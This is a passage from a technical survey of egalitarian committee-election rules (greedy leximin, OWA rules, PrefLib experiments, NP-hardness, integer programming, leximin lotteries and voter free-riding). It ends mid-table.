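The greedy rule of Böhm and colleagues keeps leximin's way of comparing committees but adds members one at a time. It works as follows:

1. On each level, ignore candidates to whom no voter gives any points. If the number of remaining candidates is no larger than the number of seats, elect them all. Otherwise leave the level empty for now.
2. Consider every remaining candidate on every level that still has a free seat. Work out the satisfaction histogram that would result from adding that candidate.
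3. Add the candidate whose histogram leximin ranks highest, and repeat until all the levels are full.

For the four friends, the rule first picks the lunch that Ben, Dora and Eric prefer, which gives them 2, 3 and 3 points and leaves only Fina at 0. Either dinner would also leave only Fina at 0, but would give at least one other friend just 1 point. Next, the rule picks the breakfast that Fina likes, the only choice that lifts her above 0, and the scores become 2, 3, 3 and 3. Last, it picks the dinner that Ben prefers, which raises the scores to 4, 4, 4 and 3. The other dinner would give 3, 5, 5 and 3. The greedy rule therefore chooses plan 4, the leximin winner.

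It does not always succeed, because it never removes a candidate. Suppose that ten voters fill two seats:

| Voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, x |
| 3 | b, x |
| 1 | a, y |
| 2 | b, y |
| 1 | a |

The greedy rule is not Pareto efficient. Candidate x has six approvals, so the rule elects x first, which leaves four voters with no approved member. Three of them approve y, and only two approve each of a and b, so y takes the other seat and one voter still has no approved member. The committee {a, b} Pareto dominates {x, y} because it gives each of the ten voters exactly one approved member.

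For a single committee with approval ballots, the rule at each step adds the candidate approved by the most voters who do not yet have an approved member, and uses the higher scores only to settle ties. It is therefore a version of the greedy Chamberlin–Courant rule. Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, cite a classic guarantee for such rules. Here it means that the greedy committee gives an approved member to at least 63% as many voters as the best committee does. This limits the number of voters with a score of 0 but does not guarantee the highest possible minimum score.

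Böhm and colleagues prove that the greedy rule can even leave the worst-off voter worse off than the utilitarian rule does. Their example uses a sequence, but it can also happen with a single committee. Here 13 voters fill three seats:

| Voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | c |
| 2 | a, c |
| 2 | b, c |
| 2 | a, x |
| 2 | b, x |
| 1 | a |
| 1 | b |

The utilitarian rule elects c, which has seven approvals, and a and b, which have five each. Every voter approves at least one of the three. The greedy rule also starts with c. Among the six voters who don't approve c, x has four supporters and a and b have three each, so the rule adds x. Of the two voters still without an approved member, one approves only a and the other only b, so the one remaining seat can't cover both.

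The greedy rule fails Pareto efficiency, safe concatenation, safe union and sub-consistency. It satisfies the independent-groups property, because the histograms of separate groups add up at every step and the choices of one group do not affect those of another.

### Rules between the utilitarian and the egalitarian

Organisers can also choose how much weight each position in the sorted list of scores receives, instead of applying criteria in a strict order. *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule*, by Elkind and Ismaili, defines a family of such rules for ranked ballots. OWA stands for ordered weighted average, which Lackner and colleagues use to write leximin as a single number. In Elkind and Ismaili's rules, a voter's score is the score of their best-ranked committee member, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

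Elkind and Ismaili describe several rules besides the utilitarian rule, maximin and leximin. One adds up the scores of the d least happy voters, which is maximin when d = 1 and the utilitarian rule when d is the number of voters. Others leave out the d least happy voters and take either the minimum or the sum of the remaining scores.

The family also contains the sum tie-breaker. If scores run from 0 to K, the weights for the sum tie-breaker amount to

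(K × lowest score + average score) / (K + 1).

Raising the lowest score by one point adds K to the numerator of this fraction. The averages of two committees differ by less than K in such a case, so the average matters only when the lowest scores are equal.

Elkind and Ismaili illustrate the family with six voters, six candidates and two seats. Three voters rank the candidates a, c, e, b, d, f from best to worst, two rank them b, d, f, a, c, e, and one ranks them e, f, d, b, c, a. Scores are Borda points, from 5 for a first choice to 0 for a last choice.

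| What the rule maximises | Winners |
|---|---|
| Lowest score (maximin) | seven of the 15 committees, including {a, d} and {e, f} |
| Lowest score, then the total | {a, d} |
| Sorted scores (leximin) | {a, d} |
| Sum of the two lowest scores | {a, b}, {a, d}, {c, d} |
| Sum of the three lowest scores | {a, b} |
| Sum of all scores (utilitarian) | {a, b} |
| Lowest score apart from the least happy voter's | {a, b} |
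| Lowest score apart from the two least happy voters' | {a, b}, {a, e} |

The committee {a, b} gives five voters their first choice, worth 5 points, and the sixth voter 2 points. The committee {a, d} gives three voters 5 points, two voters 4 and one voter 3. If committees are compared by the sum of their lowest scores, {a, d} wins when only the lowest score is counted, the two tie at 7 when the lowest two are counted, and {a, b} wins when three or more are counted. Elkind and Ismaili call plain maximin "rather indecisive", and in this election almost half the possible committees tie under it.

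Leaving out the least happy voters addresses the outlier problem, which the tie-breakers cannot. Elkind and Ismaili give the example of a conference ordering snacks for its coffee breaks, where the organisers can please 95% of the participants and make other arrangements for the few picky eaters. In the running election with four seats and approval scores, leaving out the least happy voter and maximising the lowest remaining score elects AABB, which gives 99 voters two approved members each. Maximising the sum of the remaining 99 scores instead elects AAAA.

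This protection, however, depends on a number chosen in advance. If a second voter joined the C party, one of them would count again, and the rule would have to give C a seat. Such weights also conflict with the usual view of fairness in this literature, which is that weights should fall steadily from the worst-off to the best-off, so that moving a point from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the result. Elkind and Ismaili argue that weights without this feature can still be useful for committees.

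### Tests on PrefLib elections

Böhm and colleagues wanted to find out how much the choice of tie-breaker matters in practice. They knew of no real data on elections for sequences of committees, so they built some from PrefLib, a public library of rankings. They gave each candidate one or more labels from real-world information, such as a song's genre or a sports team's US state, and treated every label as a level. Each voter approved their two highest-ranked candidates on each level, or fewer if they had ranked fewer from that level. Each level had two seats, or one if it had only two candidates. After removing very small and very large cases, they had 7,888 elections.

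The table gives the percentage of elections in which each rule reached the best possible value. The numbers in brackets give the average value each rule reached, as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Rule | Leximin optimum | Lowest voter score | Lowest level score | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100 | 100 | 39 (88) | 11 (97) |
| Sum-first | 42 | 100 | 50 (91) | 23 (98) |
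| Level-first | 38 | 100 | 56 (94) | 23 (97) |
| Greedy | 50 | 89 (99) | 39 (88) | 12 (97) |
| Utilitarian | 9 | 20 (88) | 100 | 100 |

Leximin averaged 97% of the highest possible total satisfaction, and the sum-first rule, which is designed to raise the total, averaged only 98%. In the running election, by contrast, leximin reaches only 166 of 264 points, or 63%. The utilitarian rule fell short of the highest achievable lowest score in four out of five elections, sometimes by a wide margin.

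Böhm and colleagues did not run maximin without a tie-breaker, but their results imply that it had a tie of some consequence in at least 62% of the elections. Leximin and the level-first rule both elect maximin winners, so whenever the level-first winner misses the leximin optimum, as it did in 62% of the elections, maximin must have at least two co-winners that differ in how they treat voters.

Böhm and colleagues also checked how often each rule met the conditions of the properties that it can violate. The figures are percentages of the cases they tested:

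| Property | Sum-first | Level-first | Greedy | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe concatenation | always | always | 99.1 | always |
| Safe union | always | always | 99.3 | 82.7 |
| Sub-consistency | 99.3 | 99.0 | 96.7 | always |
| Strong Pareto efficiency | always | 95.8 | 88.2 | always |
| Independent groups | 10.5 | 9.7 | always | always |

Most violations are rare, but the two tie-breaking rules failed about nine times out of ten when the election contained independent groups. Such groups seldom have the same best minimum, and the group with the lowest one sets the minimum for the others. None of the original elections had independent groups, so Böhm and colleagues made 11,880 cases by joining two or three elections into one. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often such groups occur in practice. An organiser who knows the groups can avoid the problem by holding separate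 elections, which Böhm and colleagues recommend for these two rules.

The other percentages may make the rules look somewhat better than they are. To keep the computations manageable, Böhm and colleagues discarded cases in which finding the greedy rule's winners took too long or a rule that can violate the property had 30 or more winners. For Pareto efficiency this removed 1,735 of the 7,888 elections, and elections with many ties give a tie-breaker the most opportunity to violate the property.

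### Other ballots and the limits of the data

Böhm and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other kinds of ballot. In one, voters approve only their favourite on each level. In the other, they divide ten points between their two favourites, with slightly more for the higher-ranked one. The table compares the three versions, all with two seats per level:

| Result | One approval | Two approvals | Ten points |
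|---|---|---|---|
| Number of elections | 8,870 | 7,888 | 4,160 |
| Leximin's average share of the highest total | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Sum-first rule reaches the leximin optimum | 44% | 42% | 66% |
| Greedy rule reaches the leximin optimum | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Greedy rule reaches the best lowest score | 76% | 89% | 61% |
| Utilitarian rule reaches the best lowest score | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Smallest possible share of elections with a maximin tie | 57% | 62% | 36% |

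The last row follows from the level-first results in the same way as before. Leximin loses little total satisfaction with any of the three ballots, and also with one or three seats per level, where the average never falls below 93%. The greedy rule is less reliable. With ten-point ballots, it misses the best possible lowest score in 39% of elections, though usually by little, and the sum-first rule comes closer to leximin. Böhm and colleagues promote the greedy rule as a substitute for leximin in large elections, but their data support this more strongly for approvals than for points.

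The data have weaknesses that adding ballot types would not fix. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) describes the collection that supplies nearly all the rankings. Few of its "voters" are people with a stake in the result. College team rankings account for 6,064 of the 7,888 elections, and Spotify charts for another 1,641. In the largest group, of 4,465 elections, each election covers one media outlet over one season, and each vote is the outlet's ranking of the teams in one week. An outlet's rankings probably change little from one week to the next. Voters who mostly agree can all do well together, which may be why leximin sacrifices so little. Boehmer and Schaar acknowledge that some readers may see the lack of human voters as a drawback, but point out that rankings also need to be combined in sports and multi-agent systems.

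The approvals are artificial too. A voter whose ranking includes at least two candidates from a level approves exactly two of them, whether they like all of them or none. A voter approves fewer only if their ranking includes fewer than two, so the number of approvals doesn't reflect how many candidates the voter finds acceptable.

Also, unlike in a single committee, a voter who gets nothing on one level of a sequence can make up for it on the next. A sequence with many levels therefore leaves more room to raise the minimum than a committee with a few seats. This makes the experiment weak evidence about how the rules would compare in a faculty council election, for example. Böhm and colleagues suggest comparing ordinary elections directly with their multi-level versions in future work.

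### How often ties occur

The high rate of maximin ties in the PrefLib data seems to contradict the spatial simulations in *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules*, where ties were a smaller problem than expected. The simulations used three models. In the first, voters and candidates came from the same disc. In the second, 90% of the voters clustered around one point and 10% around another. In the third, voters came from one square and candidates from another that only partly overlapped it, so some voters had no candidate nearby.

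The two findings are about different things. Aziz and colleagues broke ties at random, mapped where the winners were located, and judged the rules by whether the maps made sense. They did not report how many co-winners each election had. A map can be clear even if ties are frequent, provided that the co-winners lie in similar places. The maps do suggest that random tie-breaking did little harm when there were no true outliers. In the model with two clusters, the rule that counts the members in each voter's top ten gave the large and small clusters peaks of much more similar size than the Chamberlin–Courant rule did.

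Score scales also matter. With 100 candidates and ten seats, as in the simulations, a voter's best-ranked committee member can have any Borda score from 9 to 99, while approvals on a few levels produce small whole numbers. In the PrefLib data, the level-first rule matched leximin more often with ten-point ballots than with approvals, as one would expect if finer scores lead to fewer ties.

Approval elections for single committees appear to tie often under other rules too. Janeczko and Faliszewski generated elections from two statistical models and used data from residents' votes on local projects (participatory budgeting), mostly in Polish cities. They found that ties were "quite frequent" in elections of moderate size. They tested rules including approval Chamberlin–Courant and proportional approval voting, but not maximin or leximin. The result applies only partly to leximin, because leximin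 can separate committees that tie under approval Chamberlin–Courant.

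## Computing a winning committee

With approval ballots, counting the approvals once is enough to find a utilitarian winner. Maximin and leximin compare whole committees, so the simplest way to apply them is to score every possible committee. Elkind and Ismaili note that this is practical when there are few candidates. The Game Theory Society's 2003 election, with 24 candidates and 12 seats, had 2,704,156 possible committees, which an ordinary computer can check in minutes. With 100 candidates and ten seats, there are about 17 trillion, and each extra candidate or seat adds many more.

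### Why the problem is hard

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would lead to fast algorithms for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

Böhm and colleagues use the vertex cover problem to prove that maximin is NP-hard. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has a cover of k vertices is NP-hard. The graph becomes an election with k seats when each vertex is a candidate and each edge is a voter who approves the two candidates at its ends. A committee gives every voter a score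 of at least 1 exactly when its members form a vertex cover.

For example, four vertices that are all joined to each other have six edges. The corresponding election has four candidates and six voters, who each approve a different pair. A committee of two gives a score of 0 to the voter who approves the other two candidates, so a committee needs three seats to reach a lowest score of 1.

A fast algorithm for maximin would therefore solve vertex cover, even if it worked only for elections in which every voter approves two candidates. If every voter approved only one, the problem would be trivial. With enough seats, electing all the approved candidates is optimal, and otherwise every committee leaves some voter without an approved candidate.

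Leximin is hard for the same reason. Every leximin winner is also a maximin winner, so finding one is enough to tell whether a cover exists. The argument also applies to maximin with ties broken by total satisfaction.

Even approximating the best possible lowest score is hard. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a committee whose lowest score was at least 1% of the best possible. Whenever a cover existed, the committee's lowest score would be above 0. Since scores are whole numbers, it would be at least 1, so the committee would be a cover. The same argument applies to any other fixed percentage, so no fast algorithm can guarantee one unless P = NP. The greedy rule's 63% guarantee does not contradict this, because it concerns coverage rather than the lowest score.

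### How the scoring method matters

With ranked ballots, the difficulty depends on how voters score a committee. *Egalitarian Committee Scoring Rules* compares five methods. The last three columns of the table show whether maximin has an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly only with the number of candidates, voters or seats, and moderately with the rest of the input. "Unlikely" means that such an algorithm would contradict a standard conjecture.

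| Voter's score | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Few candidates | Few voters | Few seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points of the best-ranked member | hard | hard | yes | yes | unlikely |
| Number of members in the voter's top k | easy | hard | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda points of all members | easy | hard | yes | unlikely | unlikely |
| 1 if the voter's first choice wins | easy | easy | yes | yes | yes |
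| Borda points of the worst-ranked member | hard | easy | yes | yes | yes |

The third and fifth rows show opposite results. When a voter's score is the sum of all members' Borda points, a winning committee is easy to compute under the utilitarian rule, but maximin requires balancing the voters against each other. When a voter's score depends on the worst-ranked member, maximin becomes easy. A lowest score of at least T is possible exactly when at least k candidates remain after removing everyone to whom some voter gives fewer than T points, and any k of those remaining will do. In the election with eight voters and seven candidates from the first section, only a and e avoid the bottom two places on every ballot, so {a, e} wins with a lowest score of 2.

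The results in the "few voters" column depend on how many kinds of candidate there are. With approval ballots, two candidates with the same supporters are interchangeable, so three voters can create at most eight kinds. In the running election, a computer needs to compare only the 15 ways of dividing four seats among three parties, not all 495 committees. This shortcut doesn't work with the Borda points of all members, because almost every candidate has a different combination of points.

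Finer scores can make it computationally hard to satisfy even two voters, as Böhm and colleagues show for sequences of committees. In their construction, each level has one seat and two candidates, one worth x points to the first voter only and the other worth x points to the second voter only, where x varies between levels. Both voters can get half of the total only if the x values split into two groups with equal sums, and finding such a split is NP-hard when the numbers can be large.

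The second row is the only hard case that becomes manageable with few seats. Suppose every voter must score at least T. If some voter is still below T, the committee must include another of that voter's top k candidates, so there are at most k options to try. Repeating this until the seats run out takes at most about k^k steps, however many candidates there are. This search does not work for leximin. When no committee can satisfy everyone, leximin must still leave as few voters as possible with the lowest score, so the search cannot assume that any particular voter will be satisfied.

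Leximin can be hard to compute where maximin is easy. Consider the score in the last row and a graph in which every vertex has the same number of edges, d. Let every vertex be a candidate. For each edge between u and v, add one voter who ranks u last and v second to last, and another who ranks them the other way round. For every committee of k members, exactly k × d voters score 0, because their last choice wins, so maximin ties all committees. A voter scores 1 if their second-to-last choice wins and their last choice loses. There is one such voter for each edge with exactly one end in the committee. Leximin minimises the number of these edges, so it elects k vertices with the most edges among themselves. If the graph contains k vertices that are all joined to each other, leximin elects such a group, and deciding whether a graph of this kind contains one is NP-hard.

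### Leximin as a series of integer programs

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many elections of practical size can be solved. An integer program is the problem of finding whole numbers that maximize or minimize a linear expression subject to linear constraints. General-purpose software solves many such programs quickly, but a quick solution is not guaranteed.

*Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues, 2026) uses an integer program that Dominik Peters introduced in 2018 for Thiele rules. The same variables can be used for leximin with approval ballots. The variable x(c) is 1 if candidate c wins a seat and 0 otherwise, and y(i, j) is 1 if voter i approves at least j committee members and 0 otherwise.

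Leximin then takes a series of stages, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Stage t minimises the number of voters with a score of t or less:

minimise n − [y(1, t + 1) + y(2, t + 1) + ... + y(n, t + 1)]

subject to these conditions:

- The x(c) of all candidates add up to k.
- For each voter i, y(i, 1) + ... + y(i, k) equals the sum of x(c) over the candidates whom i approves.
- For each voter i, y(i, 1) ≥ y(i, 2) ≥ ... ≥ y(i, k).
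- For each earlier stage, the number of voters at or below that stage's score equals the minimum already found.
- Every x and y is 0 or 1.

Because the earlier numbers are fixed, minimising the number of voters with a score of t or less is the same as minimising the number with a score of exactly t. In the running election with four seats, stage 0 shows that no voter needs a score of 0. Stage 1 shows that at least 34 voters must have a score of 1 or less. Stage 2 shows that all 100 voters must have a score of 2 or less, so the procedure stops with an AABC committee. The procedure takes at most k stages.

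All the co-winners can be found by adding a condition that rules out each winner already found and solving again until no solution remains. The running example has 96 co-winners, so this would take 97 runs, and it is better to treat interchangeable candidates as one group.

Integer programs have handled large numbers of elections of a fair size. Aziz and colleagues used them in simulations to find exact maximin winners for the hard scoring methods, but left out the utilitarian rule based on the worst-ranked member because it was too difficult to compute. The abcvoting library includes leximin for approval ballots, so organisers do not have to write their own program.

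### Why one large program is awkward

A single program could in principle replace the stages by minimising the total leximin cost, in which a voter with score i adds (n + 1)^(Z − i), but these costs can be too large for standard number formats. With 100 voters and scores up to 10, a voter with a score of 0 adds 101^10, or about 1.1 × 10^20, while the largest signed 64-bit integer is about 9.2 × 10^18. Software that uses ordinary floating-point numbers keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it would lose the differences at the higher scores. Dividing all the costs by a constant doesn't help, because the ratio between the largest and the smallest stays the same.

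Böhm and colleagues ran into this limit with CP-SAT, a Google solver that works with whole numbers. Their program has a variable for each candidate, one for each voter's score, and a yes-or-no variable for each combination of voter and possible score. They found by experiment that the solver could handle numbers up to about 10^17 in its objective, so they split the scores into blocks and solved one program per block, keeping the results of earlier programs fixed. Each block contains up to ⌊17/log₁₀(n + 1)⌋ − 1 scores. For 100 voters that is 7, so one program handles scores 0 to 6 and a second handles 7 to 10.

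Ballots that divide ten points among candidates produce much higher scores, and many of the possible scores belong to no voter. When the blocks would become too numerous, Böhm and colleagues switched to a method that skips the empty scores. Its first program maximises

(n + 1) × (lowest score) − (number of voters with that score).

Raising the lowest score by one point outweighs any change in the number of voters with that score, since that number is at most n. The next program fixes both values and does the same for the next-lowest score that occurs, and so on.

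In tests on a 12-core server, leximin was the slowest of five rules. The utilitarian rule was the fastest, and the greedy rule was also much quicker than leximin. Still, the solver found a leximin winner for each of the 7,888 elections with two approvals per level, which had up to 160 candidates. The tests on ten-point ballots excluded elections with more than 80 voters or 80 candidates to avoid excessive running times. These results come from one encoding in one solver, so they do not show how much faster leximin could be.

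### Methods for other kinds of scores

Engineers and economists have developed general methods for this type of problem, which they face when they divide bandwidth or other resources. One method raises everyone's score together until some people cannot gain more without pushing someone else below the current minimum. It then fixes those people's scores and continues with the others.

This method works for resources that can be divided in any proportion, but it can get stuck on committees. Suppose two voters fill one seat and each approves a different candidate. The highest possible minimum score is 0. Either voter could get 1 while the other stays at 0, so the method can't fix either voter's score at 0 and can't continue. If the seat could be shared, both voters would get 1/2, and neither could gain more without lowering the other's score.

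A method by Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2006) avoids the problem by working with sums. It maximises the lowest score, then the sum of the two lowest scores while keeping the first result, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on. The order of the scores is not known in advance, but a small set of extra variables can express the sum of the t lowest scores as the maximum of

t × r − [d(1) + d(2) + ... + d(n)],

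where r can be any number, and d(i) is at least 0 and at least r minus voter i's score. For the meal plan with scores 0, 3, 8 and 8, setting t = 2 and r = 3 gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is the sum of the two lowest scores.

Unlike the program that counts voters at each score, this method also works with fractional scores. But it takes one run per voter, so an election with 100 voters and four seats needs 100 runs instead of at most four. In Ogryczak and Śliwiński's own tests, the counting program was much faster.

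### Ballots with a simple structure

Computing a winning committee under maximin or leximin is easier when voters' rankings are single-peaked or single-crossing. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged on a line so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Rankings are single-crossing if the voters can be put in order so that, for any two candidates, all the voters who prefer one of them come before all those who prefer the other.

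For both patterns, fast algorithms find the utilitarian and egalitarian Chamberlin–Courant winners, where a voter's score comes from their best-ranked committee member. With single-peaked rankings, a voter whose favourite candidate lies between two neighbouring committee members must rank one of those two highest in the committee. That voter's score therefore does not depend on the other members, so an algorithm can build the committee from left to right.

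Elkind and Ismaili extend these algorithms to other weights on the positions in the sorted list of scores, provided that only a few of the weights differ. Leximin has a different weight for every position, and they call its complexity an "intriguing open question". Weighting scores instead of positions appears to answer it. This means replacing each score i by a large constant minus (n + 1)^(Z − i). Higher scores still have higher values, so each voter's best member stays the same, and the committee with the highest sum of new scores is the leximin winner. Elkind and Ismaili's algorithm for single-peaked rankings maximises the sum for any scores, so it can find this committee. The same replacement works for single-crossing rankings. The new scores have about 200 digits for 100 voters and 100 candidates, but the running time remains polynomial.

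They use a similar trick for maximin with ties broken by the total. For each possible minimum z, they add a large bonus to every score of at least z and set all lower scores to 0. A committee gets the bonus from every voter only if its lowest score is at least z, so the best minimum is the highest z for which some committee does this. Maximising the sum of the adjusted scores at that z then breaks ties by the total.

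Approval ballots have similar patterns. In a candidate-interval election, the candidates can be arranged on a line so that every voter approves a consecutive stretch of them. In a voter-interval election, the voters can be arranged so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive, as might happen if support depended on age. Peters showed in 2018 that Thiele rules are easy to compute in candidate-interval elections. Allowing the integer program's variables to take fractional values turns it into a linear program, which is fast to solve. In these elections, the linear program's corner solutions, those that do not lie between two other solutions, are still whole numbers.

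The voter-interval case remained open until 2026. Earlier algorithms covered only some Thiele rules, such as those that give no points beyond a fixed number of approved members, but leximin's points never reach zero. Avramidis and colleagues found a fast algorithm for any points that never increase from one approved member to the next. Leximin's points have this form once the number of voters is known. Manurangsi and Sornat solved the same case independently in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026), using a different method that they developed with the help of AI.

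An example from Avramidis and colleagues shows why this case was difficult. Three voters approve {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, and there are two seats. If each candidate gets half a seat, every voter has a total of exactly 1, so a linear program that only counts voters with at least one member could stop at this fractional solution. But everyone who approves b, c or d also approves a, so moving fractions from those candidates to a until a has a full seat makes no voter worse off. After all such moves, the candidates who still have fractions form a candidate-interval election, which Peters's method can solve.

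Leximin does not need this repair, because its points are positive and strictly decreasing. Avramidis and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, every optimal corner solution is a whole committee. In the example, choosing a and any one of the others gives scores of 1, 1 and 2, which is better than 1, 1 and 1. The stage-by-stage procedure also works with linear programs here, because its final solutions are optimal for a single program with steep enough points. So it avoids the tiny fractions.

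Avramidis and colleagues report a result by Lassota and Sornat that Thiele rules are also easy to compute if every candidate has at most two supporters. The problem is hard in the reverse case, used in the vertex cover construction, where every voter approves at most two candidates.

### Leximin lotteries from a utilitarian solver

Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, get around the hardness results by looking for a lottery over outcomes and applying leximin to each person's expected score, which is their average score weighted by the lottery's probabilities. In the election where six voters each approve a different pair of four candidates, every committee of two gives one voter 2, four voters 1 and one voter 0. A lottery that gives all six committees the same chance gives every voter an expected score of 1, although whichever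 committee it elects still leaves one voter with 0.

Leximin lotteries are no harder to find than utilitarian winners, provided the utilitarian algorithm also works when each voter's scores are multiplied by a separate constant. For approval scores, finding the utilitarian winner with these scaled scores is simple. Each candidate's total is the sum of their supporters' constants, and the k candidates with the highest totals win. A leximin lottery over committees is therefore fast to compute, even though a single leximin committee is not.

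The algorithm uses the method of Ogryczak and Śliwiński, and maximises the sum of the t lowest expected scores for t = 1, 2, ..., n. Each step is a linear program with one variable for every possible committee, which is far too many to write down. Its dual, a linear program in which variables and conditions change places, has a manageable number of variables but one condition for every committee. To find out whether a proposed solution breaks any of these conditions, it is enough to check the committee with the highest weighted sum of scores, which the utilitarian algorithm finds. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique, needs only a limited number of these checks. The resulting lottery gives a positive chance to relatively few committees, so it can be written out in full.

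The result also holds for approximations. If the utilitarian algorithm always reaches at least a fraction α of the best weighted sum, the lottery's expected scores are at least as good, in leximin order, as α times those of any other lottery. Hartman and colleagues apply this to lotteries for dividing a public budget among projects with different costs, where maximising the weighted sum is hard but easy to approximate closely. The result also helps with committees when a voter's score is 1 if any member they approve is elected and 0 otherwise. Maximising the weighted sum is then a coverage problem, which is NP-hard, but adding members greedily reaches at least 63% of the best value. The lottery therefore has the same 63% guarantee. For a single committee, no fast algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best minimum unless P = NP.

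## What a voter can gain by misreporting

Maximin and leximin favour voters who have few approved members on the committee, and the rules identify those voters only from the ballots. A voter can therefore gain by appearing worse off than she is. Lackner and colleagues study a simple way to do this called free-riding, in which the voter withholds her approval from a candidate who will win anyway. Her recorded score drops by one, so the rule gives her more weight elsewhere.

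In their example, three voters vote on two issues. All three approve a on the first issue. On the second, voter 1 approves x, voter 2 approves y and voter 3 approves z.

| Outcome | Honest scores of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Recorded scores if voter 2 hides her support for a |
|---|---|---|
| a, x | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| a, y | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| a, z | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With honest ballots, the three outcomes tie under both maximin and leximin, and a fixed tie-breaking order might select a and x. If voter 2 instead names some other candidate on the first issue, a and y win under both rules, and her true score rises from 1 to 2.

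Lackner and colleagues prove that voters can gain from free-riding under every Thiele rule and every rule that weights positions in the sorted list of scores, except the utilitarian rule. The utilitarian rule is immune because it decides each issue separately, so a ballot on one issue does not affect the others. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) reports a result by Elkind and colleagues that, in a series of single-winner decisions, every deterministic rule that maximises the lowest satisfaction violates even a relaxed form of strategyproofness. No deterministic way of breaking ties can therefore make maximin strategyproof. The result also covers leximin, because its winners are always maximin winners.

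### When free-riding backfires

Under leximin, free-riding can never lower the free-rider's satisfaction. Let W be the committee that wins when she votes honestly and W* the one that wins when she free-rides. The candidate she leaves off her ballot is in both committees, so the false ballot lowers her recorded score by one under each and changes nobody else's. If her true score were 3 under W and 2 under W*, her recorded scores would be 2 and 1.

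The false ballot does not change how many voters score 0 under W or W*, so these numbers must be equal, or the same committee would win on both the honest and the false ballots. For W* to win on the false ballots, it must then have no more voters at score 1 than W, even with the free-rider counted among them. On her honest ballot she would not score 1 under W*, so W* would have fewer voters at score 1 than W, and leximin would have elected W* on the honest ballots. The same argument works for any other pair of scores.

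Lackner and colleagues leave open whether this holds for other rules that compare whole outcomes. The question seems to have no published answer, but a short argument settles it for Thiele rules with a fixed tie-breaking order. If the free-rider's true score for an outcome is t, hiding a winner lowers that outcome's total by f(t) points. Since f never increases, the false ballot takes no more points from an outcome that is better for her than from one that is worse, so it cannot change the result from the better outcome to the worse one.

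The result also holds for maximin, which is not a Thiele rule. The false ballot lowers the minimum under W only if the free-rider is the worst-off voter under W, and then her score under W* is even lower. For other rules that weight positions, how much hiding a winner lowers a committee's score depends on the free-rider's rank among the voters, and neither argument applies.

The guarantee depends on the hidden candidate still winning and on nobody else changing their ballot. Suppose voters 2 and 3 in the example both name b on the first issue. The outcome b, x then gives everyone a recorded score of 1, while every outcome with a gives somebody a score of 0. Both rules therefore elect b, whom nobody approves, and the two free-riders get nothing.

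Free-riding is riskier under sequential rules, which settle one issue at a time and take earlier results into account. Lackner and colleagues give an example for sequential maximin with five voters and five issues, where ties go to *a*.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | a | b | b | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | a | b | a |
| Voter 3 | b | a | a | c | b |
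| Voters 4 and 5 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Winner with honest ballots | a | a | a | b | b |
| Winner if voter 1 names b on issue 2 | a | a | b | a | a |

With honest ballots, voter 1 wins issues 2, 4 and 5. If she free-rides on issue 2, she wins issue 3. But voters 2 and 3 are then as badly off as she appears to be, and no single candidate on issue 4 or 5 can help all three. Tie-breaking gives both issues to candidate a, and her true score falls from 3 to 2. Free-riding can also backfire under sequential leximin and under every sequential Thiele rule except the utilitarian one.

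Lackner and colleagues estimated this risk in 1,000 simulated elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four candidates per issue. Voters and candidates were random points on a square, and voters approved the nearest candidate and any others almost as near. For each voter, they took the issues where free-riding would change her satisfaction and calculated the share where it would lower it. This share averaged 3.7% for sequential proportional approval voting and 17.2% for sequential leximin. The closer a rule was to leximin, the more voters could gain from free-riding and the more could lose.

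They call the risk considerable, but a free-ride that makes any difference under sequential leximin helps the voter about five times out of six. The simulations also cover only sequential rules, and if leximin compares whole outcomes, there is no risk as long as the hidden candidate still wins.

### Finding a successful free-ride

Finding the winners is already NP-hard under maximin and leximin, but a voter might learn from a forecast that her candidate will win. Lackner and colleagues show that, even then, deciding whether she could withdraw her approval without making the candidate lose is NP-hard under leximin. Under maximin it is coNP-hard, which means that deciding whether withdrawing would make the candidate lose is NP-hard.

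Sequential rules make the winners easy to compute, but the long-term effects of free-riding are hard to judge. Deciding whether any free-ride would raise a voter's satisfaction is NP-complete under sequential maximin and sequential proportional approval voting, although checking a proposed free-ride is easy. For sequential leximin, the proof covers a looser kind of free-riding, in which the issue may go to another candidate the voter approves.

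These results offer limited protection because they concern the worst case. In the experiments by Böhm and colleagues, a standard solver found leximin winners in thousands of elections. Lackner and colleagues acknowledge that solvers weaken the protection, but argue that free-riding appeals to voters because it is simple, and that anyone able to solve such problems could use more powerful manipulations. But a voter who expects a near-unanimous winner can hide her approval and hope to gain without solving anything.

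### Hiding support in a single committee

Free-riding works the same way when voters elect one committee. Suppose there are two seats, 98 voters approve a and b, one approves only a, and one approves a and c.

| Committee | Honest scores: 98 voters, the a-only voter, the c supporter | Recorded scores if the c supporter hides a |
|---|---|---|
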